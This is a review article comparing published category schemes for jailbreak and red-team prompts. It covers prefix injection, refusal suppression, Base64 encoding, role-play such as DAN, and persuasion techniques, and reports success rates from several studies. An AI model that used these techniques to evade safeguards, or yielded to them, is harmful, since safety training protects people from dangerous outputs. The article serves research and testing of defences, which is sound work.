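# Published category schemes for jailbreak and red-team prompts, compared

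## What a category scheme for jailbreak prompts sorts

A jailbreak prompt is text meant to get a language model to give an answer that its safety training would have it refuse. Users have shared such prompts on forums since 2022, and researchers have collected these and written many more. To keep track of them, researchers sort the prompts into categories such as role-play, encoded text and appeals to authority. A published set of these categories is a scheme, which many authors call a taxonomy. Nearly every paper has its own scheme, and much of the disagreement between schemes comes from sorting by different criteria.

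### Safety training and the prompts that test it

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and at that stage it will continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate examples of good responses, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which often follows, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers adjust the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, uses the comparisons without the second model. Safety training is the part of this training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It gives the model a learned tendency to refuse rather than a fixed list of forbidden sentences. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues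 (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, observe that models trained in these ways can still produce unsafe content, sometimes in reply to innocent questions. Many developers therefore add guardrails, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt that gets past a system's safeguards and draws out what the system would normally refuse. So if a model answers a harmful question asked plainly, its answer to a disguised version doesn't show that the disguise worked. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, therefore holds that testers need a standard set of requests that models refuse. As a starting point for version 0.5 of the benchmark, it took 1,200 plain prompts from its existing safety test.

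A red-team prompt is any prompt written to test a model for unsafe behaviour, whether or not it hides its purpose. Some jailbreak prompts are not red-team prompts, since a forum user may write one only to get a forbidden answer. Many red-team prompts are jailbreak prompts, but others are plain requests. Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack an Italian language model and collected 1,364 conversations. In 110 of these, the students asked directly without using any technique, and seven of those attempts succeeded. A scheme for red-team prompts therefore needs a category for plain requests, which a scheme for jailbreak prompts can omit.

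### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. For example, the developer of a customer-service bot gives the model standing instructions (the system prompt), and the model also reads customers' messages and perhaps web pages or emails. An attacker may type the overriding text directly or plant it in a document that the model will read.

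Jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to confuse. In *SoK*, which proposes a prompt injection scheme named PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and a prompt injection by its mechanism, the model's failure to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted text. Under these definitions the two overlap, but neither contains the other. An attacker who makes a support bot recommend a competitor has broken only the company's rules, so the attack is an injection but not a jailbreak. Someone who wraps a harmful request in a sentimental story and sends it to a model with no system prompt has written a jailbreak but not an injection, because it overrides no one's instructions.

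Researchers disagree about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, which introduced the MLCommons scheme (version 0.7 of the programme), treat jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection, restricted to evading safety policy. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, use the two terms for the same thing. In their example, a user asks an English-to-Spanish translation application for Hindi instead. A Hindi reply is harmless, but they count it as a jailbreak because the output departs from what the developer intended.

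These definitions determine which prompts a scheme has to cover. Damianakis and Psounis exclude collections of harmful requests that contain no instructions to override, and they classify 20 of the 24 templates in one agent-safety benchmark as jailbreaks, which fall outside their scope. The definitions have less effect on the categories themselves. PIAtlas includes personas, bans on refusing and meaningless strings of characters from jailbreak research because attackers use them for both jailbreaking and prompt injection.

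### What there is to sort

A common kind of jailbreak prompt places a harmful question inside a story, casts the model as a character without rules, and disguises one word of the question with a cipher. Published schemes will classify such a prompt differently.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) says that an attacker usually starts from a harmful question and conceals its intent in a new prompt. The most basic division is therefore between the request, meaning the harmful thing the attacker wants, and everything around it. A scheme that sorts by request puts prompts into harm categories such as violent crime, privacy or hate, regardless of any story or cipher used to disguise the request.

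A scheme can also sort prompts by the role or story around the request, or by the form of the text. The two are independent, since the example's author could remove the cipher and keep the story, or the reverse. Another basis is the reason a prompt gives for complying, such as a claim of professional authority, an emergency or an appeal to fairness. The example gives no such reason, though its author could easily add one. Reasons and stories can be similar. Damianakis and Psounis put a real-world purpose in one class and a fictional world in another, so their scheme separates a user who claims to need a detail for a novel from one who has the model act out the novel.

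The remaining two possibilities concern how the attack came about, which a reader cannot always see in the text. The search method is how someone found or generated the prompt. A person may write it by hand, a second language model may rewrite it until a version works, or a program may use the target's internal calculations (its gradients) to find a string of characters that helps the attack. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 attack methods largely by search method, into human-based, obfuscation-based, heuristic-based, feedback-based, fine-tuning-based and parameter-based methods. However, "human-based" describes a prompt's origin and "obfuscation-based" a property of its text, so a prompt that a person obfuscated by hand could fit both. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that detect attacks, has a similar mismatch. Its three categories supposedly differ by generation methodology, but their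 names (obfuscation, psychological hacking, semantic and structural manipulation) describe what the prompts contain.

An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read replies, while one with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals. Gradient search needs white-box access to the model it runs on, but anyone can paste the resulting string into a chat window and try it on another model. Giarrusso and colleagues allowed their students to do this with strings that earlier researchers had published. They call automatic attacks a dimension independent of their seven families of technique, but they labelled a conversation that relied mainly on such a string "automatic attacks" instead of assigning it to a family, which treats the two as alternatives. Damianakis and Psounis leave the search method out of their scheme and classify such strings by what they look like.

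Few schemes sort prompts by only one kind of feature. Damianakis and Psounis extracted 1,488 categories from 44 published schemes, standards and sets of labels. They judged that 779 describe, at least in part, how an attacker builds the text. The other 709 describe other things, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. Their sample includes schemes for prompt injection and general security standards, so the proportion for jailbreak schemes alone may differ.

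### Why harm and attack categories are independent

A harm category groups requests by subject, while an attack category groups prompts by how they try to get the request answered. Rao and colleagues made this distinction early, calling technique and intended harm orthogonal, meaning that an attacker can pursue one harm through many techniques and use one technique for many harms. If the writer of the example prompt replaced the question with one about a different crime and kept the story, the character and the cipher, the harm category would change but the attack category would stay the same.

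MLCommons built its benchmark on this independence. For version 1.0, the testers chose 264 plain requests, 24 for each of eleven harm categories, and applied twelve attacks to them. They later dropped one attack from the analysis because their automated judge could not handle it. Every altered prompt keeps the harm category of the request it came from. In the version 0.7 paper, Maple and colleagues add a third term, risk, which combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity. They also explain that harm categories alone are not enough, because developers cannot learn from a reported failure on "policy evasion" whether an encoded text or a role-play got through, and the two need different repairs.

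The attack category and the subject category are independent of each other, but an attack's success depends on both. A cipher may work well for one subject and badly for another, depending on how thoroughly developers trained the model to refuse each. In version 1.0, attacks increased unsafe responses most for requests about violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. The measured success of an attack category therefore depends partly on the mix of requests the testers chose.

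### Terms for comparing schemes

An axis is one respect in which attacks can differ, such as the form of the text, where plain wording and cipher are two positions. Granularity is how finely a scheme divides attacks. The MLCommons scheme has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, while PIAtlas has six classes, 34 techniques (named ways of attacking) and 131 sub-techniques. A claim to cover "every category" means little unless it specifies the level. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, for example, includes at least one mechanism from each of the eight categories but not all seventeen mechanisms.

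A single-label scheme gives each prompt exactly one category. The MLCommons scheme, for example, classifies each prompt by its dominant mechanism. The category shares add up to 100 per cent, but if a prompt uses several devices, only one is recorded. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a separate category for mixed attacks as a compromise, which records that a prompt combines devices but not, by itself, which ones.

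A multi-label scheme lets a prompt carry several categories, so the example could count as both role-play and encoding. Giarrusso and colleagues label conversations this way, and the counts in their table add up to 2,457 labels for 1,364 conversations, including the two auxiliary labels for automatic attacks and for no technique. Damianakis and Psounis likewise report that the median template in their benchmark collection belongs to two classes. However, 99.2 per cent of the templates belong to the class for manipulating the instruction itself, and a plain command is enough to qualify, so many of these combinations are a command plus one other device.

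A placement rule is a written rule for classifying borderline attacks. In PIAtlas, for example, a persona the attacker gives the model belongs to one class, and a role the attacker claims in prose for a human belongs to another. Such rules let two people label the same prompts alike. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model apply their rules and compared its labels with the first author's on 300 records. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of labels matched at 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the finer-grained techniques. Because the first author helped design the scheme, this check doesn't show how well an outsider would do.

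The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts whose responses a judge, human or automatic, finds unsafe. In the Rome exercise, 105 of 696 conversations that used impersonation or fiction succeeded, a rate of 15.1 per cent. The rate depends on what the judge counts as success. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* has a strict standard, under which the model must not refuse and its answer must be harmful, relevant to the request, and detailed and accurate enough to help. Rao and colleagues describe an awkward intermediate case, in which an attack disrupts the model but not in the way intended. For example, an attempt to extract a hidden prompt may only make the system stop responding.

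The rate also needs a baseline. Across the eight models in version 1.0, 11.08 per cent of responses to plain requests were unsafe, against 18.65 per cent under attack. MLCommons calls this difference, here 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. In the version 1.0 report, Maple and colleagues suggest possible reasons for this, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered text, errors by the judge, and refusals triggered by the recognisable style of a jailbreak.

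### What people use schemes for

Testers use schemes to choose their tests. According to the version 0.7 paper, testers without a scheme focus on well-known role-play templates and neglect less visible attacks, so a model that resists the famous prompts looks safer than it is. Damianakis and Psounis found a similar gap in prompt injection, where the agent benchmarks commonly used to evaluate defences cover only two to four of the six classes in their scheme.

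Testers also use schemes to report results by category. An overall attack success rate may fall between two releases of a benchmark because models improved or because the testers changed the mix of attacks, and rates by category help distinguish these causes. This works better when the categories do not overlap.

People who build detectors have less reason to want one label per prompt, since any recognisable technique in the text may help to reveal the attack. Their purpose also affects which attacks they include. *BELLS-O* leaves out attacks that a program must generate afresh for each target, because it tests whether a detector notices an attempt, regardless of whether the attempt would work on a given model. Giarrusso and colleagues judged their data too small to train a detector, so they put their category scheme into the instructions of GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and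 asked it to spot jailbreaks in 91 conversations where the attack had succeeded. It caught 65.9 per cent without the scheme and 78.0 per cent with it, catching thirteen it had missed before and missing two it had caught. Because the test included no harmless conversations, a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent, and the experiment does not show whether the scheme also produces more false alarms.

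Developers can use the same categories to find which disguises are missing from their safety training examples. Damianakis and Psounis attribute part of the success of obfuscation to such a gap. They say models can read encoded or reworded text, but adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, includes few attacks in those forms. They argue that this training has to target techniques and sub-techniques, because a class as broad as "obfuscation" covers ciphers, misspellings and translation, and examples of one may do little for the others.

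## Schemes derived from an account of why attacks work

Some researchers start from a theory and work out which kinds of attack it implies. The theory may be about how models are trained, how language is structured or how people persuade one another. MLCommons calls the finest categories in its scheme mechanisms, but it did not derive them from such a theory.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

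Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed an explanation that many later authors have borrowed. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for the failure that occurs when a prompt sets these objectives against each other, forcing the model either to answer unsafely or to respond in a way that the first two kinds of training heavily penalise.

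Wei and colleagues' main example is prefix injection, in which the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows it. Refusals hardly ever follow such a phrase in pretraining text, so the model is then likely to continue with the answer. Refusal suppression forbids the wording that refusals normally use. Style injection demands a style in which the model's stock refusals are unlikely. Wei and colleagues also explain role-play this way, including the widely shared "DAN" prompt (short for "Do Anything Now"), which combines dense instructions about a character with a fixed label at the start of each reply.

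The other failure, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining text is far more varied than safety training examples. A model can learn to read a form of text without learning to refuse harmful requests in that form. Wei and colleagues' clearest case is Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. They also list simple ciphers, Morse code, synonyms for sensitive words, words split into pieces, and translation. Some of their cases don't disguise the request, such as burying it among unrelated ones or demanding an unusual output format. If a prompt uses both a cipher and a story about a character without rules, the cipher belongs under mismatched generalization and the character under competing objectives.

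The boundary between the two categories is unclear even within the paper. Style injection illustrates competing objectives, and a demand for output in JSON, a data format for computer programs, illustrates mismatched generalization, but Wei and colleagues also tested a style injection that demands JSON. Base64 is similarly hard to classify. The attack works better when the model must also reply in Base64, which they attribute to the partly written answer's influence on whether the model goes on to refuse. Prefix injection exploits the same influence.

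### The 2023 tests

Wei and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2023 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI and Claude v1.3 from Anthropic. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so developers had already worked on requests of this kind. They applied 30 methods to each, counting the unaltered request and several deliberately weakened versions of attacks. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 further requests that GPT-4 had written and that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. The three researchers labelled the responses by hand. An answer counted as a success if it was harmful and on the topic, whatever its quality, which is a looser standard than the one in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*

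The table shows the percentage of the 32 requests that got an unsafe answer in the tests by Wei and colleagues. Each request accounts for about three percentage points.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral opening | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
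| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| The same three with style injection and website content | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| At least one attack succeeds | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the larger set, at least one of the three best attacks worked for 96 per cent of requests to GPT-4 and 99 per cent of those to Claude. These figures are for models from 2023 and don't measure how current models respond to the same attacks.

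The weakened versions were meant to test the explanation. Reversing the rules in refusal suppression removed its effect on all three models, and a neutral opening removed most of the effect of prefix injection on the two OpenAI models. On Claude, prefix injection failed in both versions, so that comparison is uninformative. The other comparisons show that the content of the instruction matters, but not that objectives compete inside the model. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they have only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses because the models are proprietary.

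Their interpretation of Claude's results is also indirect. They write that every role-play attack failed on Claude, although in their table one succeeded 9 per cent of the time. They attribute this resistance to training aimed at role-play. Consistent with this, Claude refused even a harmless control question under two of the four role-play prompts. Since other attacks still worked, they conclude that training against one kind of prompt isn't enough.

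The strongest attacks on GPT-4 and Claude combined both failure modes. The scheme has categories for the parts of such an attack but no single category for the whole.

### The training-domain scheme

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues; preprint 2025, published in *Neurocomputing* in 2026) keeps both failure modes and adds a third. It describes a model's training in terms of regions of text, called domains. The self-supervised domain is everything the model saw in pretraining. The helpful and harmful domains contain the responses that developers marked as helpful or harmful in the preference data used to align the model. Each response has separate scores for helpfulness and harmfulness, both from 0 to 1. A response can score high on both, so the two domains overlap.

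On this map, competing objectives corresponds to the overlap between the helpful and harmful domains, where training may lead the model to favour helpfulness. Mismatched generalization corresponds to pretraining text that the preference data do not cover. The new failure, lack of robustness, corresponds to parts of the harmful domain with too few examples for reliable refusals. There, a small change such as a typo, a synonym or an added string of characters may get an answer.

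Peláez-González and colleagues divide mismatched generalization into input and output forms. In the output form, the attacker interferes with the response as the model generates it, for example by writing its opening words or changing the settings for how the model picks the next word. They separate the two because a filter on users' prompts may catch the input form but not the output form, which vendors have to prevent by withholding the functions that allow it.

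Attacks that fit several failures go into the mixed category. A table also lists which failures each of ten published methods exploits. Three methods combine competing objectives with lack of robustness, three combine mismatched generalization with lack of robustness, two combine the original failure modes (competing objectives and mismatched generalization), and two exploit all three. The table supplies some of the detail that the label "mixed" leaves out, but it classifies published methods rather than prompts. It enters all of Wei and colleagues' attacks on one line, as a combination of the two original modes, although Base64 or refusal suppression alone was meant to illustrate just one.

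Below the top level, the scheme goes back to sorting attacks by how attackers construct prompts. It divides robustness attacks by the attacker's access to the model, by whether the attack alters the request or adds new text, and by whether the result is readable. These divisions are practical, since unreadable text is easier to filter out. But they don't represent different causes, even though the researchers present their scheme as an alternative to sorting by construction.

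The line between no training examples and too few is also hard to draw. Wei and colleagues put synonyms for sensitive words under mismatched generalization. Peláez-González and colleagues put synonym substitution under lack of robustness, and they classify changes of word order inconsistently, as mismatched generalization in one published attack (FlipAttack) and as a robustness attack in another (ReNeLLM). They based these placements on reading the literature and did not test them experimentally.

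### Levels of language

Rao and colleagues objected in 2023 that existing classifications were ad hoc and had no theoretical basis. Nobody can list every possible technique, they argued, but every prompt is a piece of language, so the levels at which linguists describe language could supply the categories. They use the linguistic terms by analogy and don't claim that the definitions match exactly. They distinguish five levels:

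- Orthographic techniques change the script or encoding of the text, as ciphers and transliteration do.
- Lexical techniques depend on particular words or phrases. Rao and colleagues also place here the strings of characters that a gradient search produces.
- Morpho-syntactic techniques exploit the structure of a sequence of words, for example by leaving a sentence for the model to complete.
- Semantic techniques work mainly through literal meaning, such as a direct order to disregard earlier instructions or a set of misleading worked examples.
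- Pragmatic techniques depend on meaning in context. They include role-play, pleading, and a harmful task presented as some other task.

The scheme separately classifies the attacker's intent as leaking information, generating content that breaks the system's rules, or degrading the system's performance. This classification is coarse because the second category covers most of the subjects that other researchers list as harm categories. Rao and colleagues use the same three categories to classify what the attack achieved.

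They allow several labels per attack because an attack "might often combine different fundamental techniques". One of their examples is labelled semantic for its direct order, pragmatic for its imagined character and morpho-syntactic for its unfinished sentence. The story-and-cipher prompt described above would be both pragmatic and orthographic.

Rao and colleagues also reclassified the attacks from *Jailbroken*, and their categories don't match its two failure modes. They label prefix injection morpho-syntactic, refusal suppression semantic and role-play pragmatic, although Wei and colleagues attribute all three to competing objectives. Rao and colleagues place style injection under two levels, but they don't use multiple labels consistently. They label the attack that combines Base64 with prefix injection and refusal suppression as orthographic, but not as morpho-syntactic or semantic,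 the labels they give to prefix injection and refusal suppression separately.

Rao and colleagues believe that the five levels cover every attack by someone without access to the model's parameters, but they don't claim that the techniques listed within each level are exhaustive. The claim about levels is plausible mainly because any text has spelling, words, syntax, literal meaning and context. A new attack will therefore fit one of the levels, but its level may not be informative. A reader can look for the levels in the prompt, which is an advantage over the failure modes. Borderline cases still require judgement, because a prompt counts as semantic when meaning plays the largest part, and every prompt that works has a meaning. Rao and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed on the outcomes of attacks, but not how well they agreed on the levels.

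Rao and colleagues compared how often each technique succeeded. They wrote 55 attacks on systems for translation, hate-speech classification, code generation and summarisation, and combined 37 of them with 100 ordinary inputs each, which gave 3,700 prompts. The models included GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and OPT-175B, an open model from Meta. Pragmatic attacks that build an imaginary situation did best, followed by orthographic ones. This ranking depends on GPT-4's judgements of whether an attack had worked, which were unreliable. By the counts in their table, GPT-4 agreed with a set of simple programmed checks in only about 61 per cent of cases, and some attacks misled it while it was judging them. When they corrected the rates against human judgements, the measured success rate of pleading rose markedly.

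### Persuasion techniques from social science

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) bases its scheme on theories of how people are persuaded. It lists 40 persuasion techniques drawn from research in psychology, communication, sociology, marketing and natural language processing, and cites the literature behind them. Each technique has a name, a definition and a harmless illustration. Zeng, Lin and colleagues suggest that models may be open to persuasion because their training text contains so much of it, and report that the word "persuasion" occurs over 1.5 million times in C4, a widely used training corpus. That count shows exposure to the subject, which is weak evidence for how an attack works.

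Zeng and colleagues group 40 persuasion techniques into broader strategies based on a message's source, content or audience. Credibility-based strategies, for example, concern the source, and norm-based ones the audience. They count 13 strategies in their text, but their table has 15 row labels. They classify 31 of the techniques as ethical and nine as unethical, based on whether they harm the person being persuaded. Some placements are hard to follow. For example, reciprocity comes under a linguistic strategy, while favours and negotiation come under exchange.

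Zeng and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which treats the model as a human-like communicator, from attacks that treat it as an algorithm, such as meaningless strings and rare languages, and attacks that treat it as a follower of instructions, such as role-play and imaginary scenes. Their list of 40 persuasion techniques therefore covers only part of what jailbreak prompts do, but in much greater detail than the other schemes. Peláez-González and colleagues count persuasion as one type of competing objective, Rao and colleagues include it among pragmatic techniques, and Giarrusso and colleagues put all 40 techniques in one of their seven families.

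Zeng and colleagues used a language model to generate the test prompts for their persuasion study, then checked whether each prompt used the technique they had asked for. They found that 92.9 per cent did, and that fewer than 10 per cent overlapped with other approaches such as imaginary scenes. The check doesn't show that independent readers would choose the same labels, because confirming an expected label is easier than choosing one of 40. The study also used one technique per prompt and one message per conversation, but Zeng and colleagues note that people usually mix techniques and persuade over several turns.

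### Predicting attacks and checking causes

The main argument for starting from a theory is that it can suggest attacks nobody has tried. Wei and colleagues devised many of their attacks from the two failure modes. Their account also implies that a more capable model may have new weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in Base64, while GPT-4 could read them and sometimes answered. GPT-4 had trouble with a simple letter-substitution cipher, but Wei and colleagues suggested that a successor might learn to follow it. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies the two failure modes to models that process images as well as text. Peláez-González and colleagues used their scheme to identify a gap, since they knew of no attack that exploited competing objectives through images. But these predictions are broad. Mismatched generalization implies that safety training will fail on some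 forms of text it did not cover, but not which ones.

An account of why attacks work can also suggest fixes. Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives come from what developers optimise, so larger models and more data won't remove the problem, and developers may have to incorporate human values during pretraining. For mismatched generalization, they say safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot recognise a harmful request written in it. These fixes are useful only if the cause has been identified correctly, and a prompt's text alone is not enough to identify it.

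To decide that a prompt exploits mismatched generalization, a researcher has to know what the safety training covered, which developers of commercial models rarely publish. Researchers may instead infer a gap in the training from the attack's success, but then the label adds no information beyond the fact that the attack worked. The correct label can also change between versions of a model. If a developer adds encoded requests to the safety training and an encoded prompt still works, it must work for another reason, so it may belong in a different category.

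Researchers who use the same vocabulary disagree about particular attacks. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Mamun and colleagues, 2023) attributes strings found by gradient search to competing objectives, because the search looks for text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. Peláez-González and colleagues attribute the same strings to lack of robustness. Both could be right, since the first explanation covers what the string does and the second covers why so small an addition has any effect. Researchers also classify attacks that use agreeable openings differently. Wei and colleagues attribute attacks that request such an opening to competing objectives, while Peláez-González and colleagues put openings that the attacker writes directly into the model's output under mismatched generalization. The two attacks involve different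 access to the model, but in both the model continues from words that make a refusal unlikely.

*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes the success of multi-turn attacks to both competing objectives and mismatched generalization, because the model follows instructions across turns and safety training contains few such conversations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination lies outside its safety training. If so, combined attacks would fall under mismatched generalization, even when one of the techniques exploits competing objectives.

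Sorting by cause also groups prompts that look very different. Wei and colleagues classify translation, Base64 and a request for an article in the style of a particular website as mismatched generalization. A single success rate for the category would hide large differences. In their tests on Claude v1.3, Base64 succeeded for 38 per cent of requests, a letter-substitution cipher for 3 per cent, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols, for none. A tester who included only leetspeak would have reported that Claude resisted the whole category.

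Researchers with access to a model's internals can test more directly whether types of jailbreak share a cause. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) does this by averaging, for each type, the difference in the model's internal activity between disguised and plain versions of the same requests. If two types work in a similar way, their averages should be similar, and an intervention based on one should also make the other less successful.

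*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, trained on nine attack methods and tested on a tenth. Accuracy on the unseen method was often worse than random guessing and typically averaged below 70 per cent. The exception was a version of the open model Mistral without safety fine-tuning, on which the probes did consistently better. The result is evidence against a single cause behind all jailbreaks. It is less informative about the two failure modes, because the researchers held out single methods rather than a whole failure mode.

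*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) also questions this explanation. Across 20 open-weight models, a prompt that broke one model was more likely to break another if it worked strongly on the first and the two models represented text similarly. The paper interprets this as evidence that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in those representations, not just a failure of safety training to generalize. But the finding doesn't rule out mismatched generalization, since models with similar representations may also have similar gaps in their safety training.

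## Schemes built from prompts collected online

Several teams gathered jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord (a chat service divided into invitation-only groups) and websites that collect them, then looked for recurring features. This method doesn't require knowing what a model's safety training covered. The resulting schemes describe what the prompt writers did, without starting from a claim about why it works. Their categories depend heavily on where each team found its prompts and how it grouped them.

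### Ten patterns from 78 prompts

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) uses 78 prompts, dating from February to April 2023, from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users posted jailbreak prompts and voted on them. The paper defines a jailbreak prompt as a reusable template with a slot for the user's question, so its scheme classifies prompts by the type of disguise and lists harm categories separately.

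The researchers used open coding, a method from qualitative research in which readers label material and revise the labels until they fit the material. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts separately, met to settle their differences, merged some categories and added others, then sorted everything again until they agreed. They began with eight patterns from an online guide to prompting, so the coding was not completely open. They report the final consensus but not how often they agreed before discussion.

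The result was ten patterns in three types:

- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but keeps the aim of getting a question answered. Its patterns are character role-play, assumed responsibility and research experiment.
- Attention shifting changes the task as well as the setting, so that the model is supposedly continuing a text, reasoning through a problem, running a program or translating.
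- Privilege escalation tries to get the restrictions lifted altogether. The prompt invokes a superior model, an administrator ("sudo") mode or a simulated jailbreak.

A prompt can have several patterns and belong to several types. Liu and colleagues found pretending in 97.44 per cent of the prompts (76), privilege escalation in 17.96 per cent (14) and attention shifting in 6.41 per cent (5). Only two prompts did not involve pretending: one asked the model to guess the output of a short program, and the other asked it to simulate a "developer mode". A stricter reader might count the second as pretending too.

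The pretending label fits 76 of the 78 prompts, so it barely distinguishes one from another. The other two prompts are too few to show how well attacks work without pretending. Thirteen of the fourteen privilege escalation prompts also use pretending, so the success rate for privilege escalation is effectively the rate for the two combined.

The prompts are spread almost as unevenly across patterns as across types. Judging by the numbers of attempts in Liu and colleagues' results table, about 70 prompts use character role-play and about 62 use assumed responsibility, so at least 54 use both. About ten use the superior-model pattern, and each of the other seven patterns has between one and three prompts. Simulated jailbreaking had the highest success rate, 93.5 per cent, and program execution the lowest, 69.0 per cent, but each rate is based on only two prompts.

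Liu and colleagues say pretending dominates because it is easy. Anyone can invent a character, whereas a translation trick takes two languages and a sudo prompt takes some knowledge of computing. They add that users already knew pretending worked. Copying probably also contributed, because their sample includes several versions of the DAN prompt, each counted as a separate pretending prompt. In their tests, version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and version 9.0 in all 200.

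### Dividing up the pretending prompts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit and Discord. They removed duplicates and prompts that users had voted down, but kept every variant of DAN. They studied only prompts that read as natural text, which excludes the meaningless strings that a gradient search produces.

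Their method, thematic coding, is close to open coding. Three researchers each drafted a set of patterns and broader categories, and the team revised these into a codebook. Two coders then applied it to the prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.873. This measure of agreement corrects for matches that would happen by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Liu's team reports no comparable figure.

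The scheme of Yu and colleagues has ten patterns in four categories and a fifth category for combinations:

- Disguised intent presents the request as research or as a joke.
- Role play gives the model a persona or an imagined scenario.
- Structured response prescribes the form of the answer, such as an uncommon language, a given opening or a program.
- Virtual AI simulation has the model imitate another AI, which may have more privileges, opposite behaviour or a different identity.
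- Hybrid strategies combine several of these.

Most of what Liu's team called pretending now falls into three categories, depending on whether the model plays a character, plays an AI or helps with supposed research. This is an improvement, but virtual AI simulation and role play still account for 359 of the 448 prompts, or 80 per cent. These two categories are also hard to separate, because a figure such as DAN is both a persona with defined traits and a fictional AI. The high agreement between coders suggests that they had a working rule for such cases, although another team might choose a different one.

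Only 37 prompts, about 8 per cent, are hybrids, which is surprising given that the prompts in Liu and colleagues' study have two patterns each on average. Definitions explain part of the gap. A prompt that asks the model to act as an AI with special privileges belongs to two types in the earlier scheme, pretending and privilege escalation, but has only one pattern, superior mode, in the later one. The reported share of combined attacks therefore depends on how a scheme defines its categories. Like the "mixed" category in the training-domain scheme, the hybrid label also doesn't show which strategies a prompt combines.

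"Text continuation" has a different meaning in each of the two schemes. Liu and colleagues use it for a shift to story-writing, while Yu and colleagues use it for an opening that steers the rest of the reply, which is close to the prefix injection described by Wei and colleagues.

### Coding sentences instead of prompts

If nearly every prompt casts the model as a character, a whole-prompt label hides most of the differences. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, a visual tool for studying jailbreak prompts, coded the sentences inside the prompts from Liu's collection. Two of the researchers and an outside security expert coded separately and then merged their results through discussion. They settled on eight kinds of sentence, which they call components:

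- scene introduction, which gives background;
- subject characteristic, which describes a character's personality or morals;
- task operation, which tells the model what to do;
- output specification, which sets the content or format of the answer;
- output constraint, which rules out certain replies;
- dialogue example;
- requirement reminder, which repeats an earlier rule;
- question placeholder, the gap for the request.

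Output constraint is separate from output specification because it includes bans on refusing, the refusal suppression described by Wei and colleagues.

Feng and colleagues then counted the components in each of the ten patterns. Character descriptions make up 208 of the 530 sentences counted under character role-play, 291 of 581 under assumed responsibility and 107 of 281 under superior model. These three patterns have different names, but the largest part of the text in each describes someone with no ethical limits. Some of this resemblance arises because the same prompts appear under more than one pattern. Program-execution prompts differ, with instructions making up 15 of their 33 sentences.

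Components also allow a more direct test of what matters in a prompt, because a user of the tool can delete, reword or replace one and run the altered prompt again. In a case study with GPT-3.5, one security expert found that deleting or replacing the character description weakened a prompt far more than changing any other component, and saw similar results with some other prompts. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on their most successful prompt. Removing the emphasis on the character's immorality, or the ban on refusing, cut its success rate by almost half, while changing the AI character's name made little difference. Both results come from a few prompts, so they don't establish what makes role-play attacks work in general.

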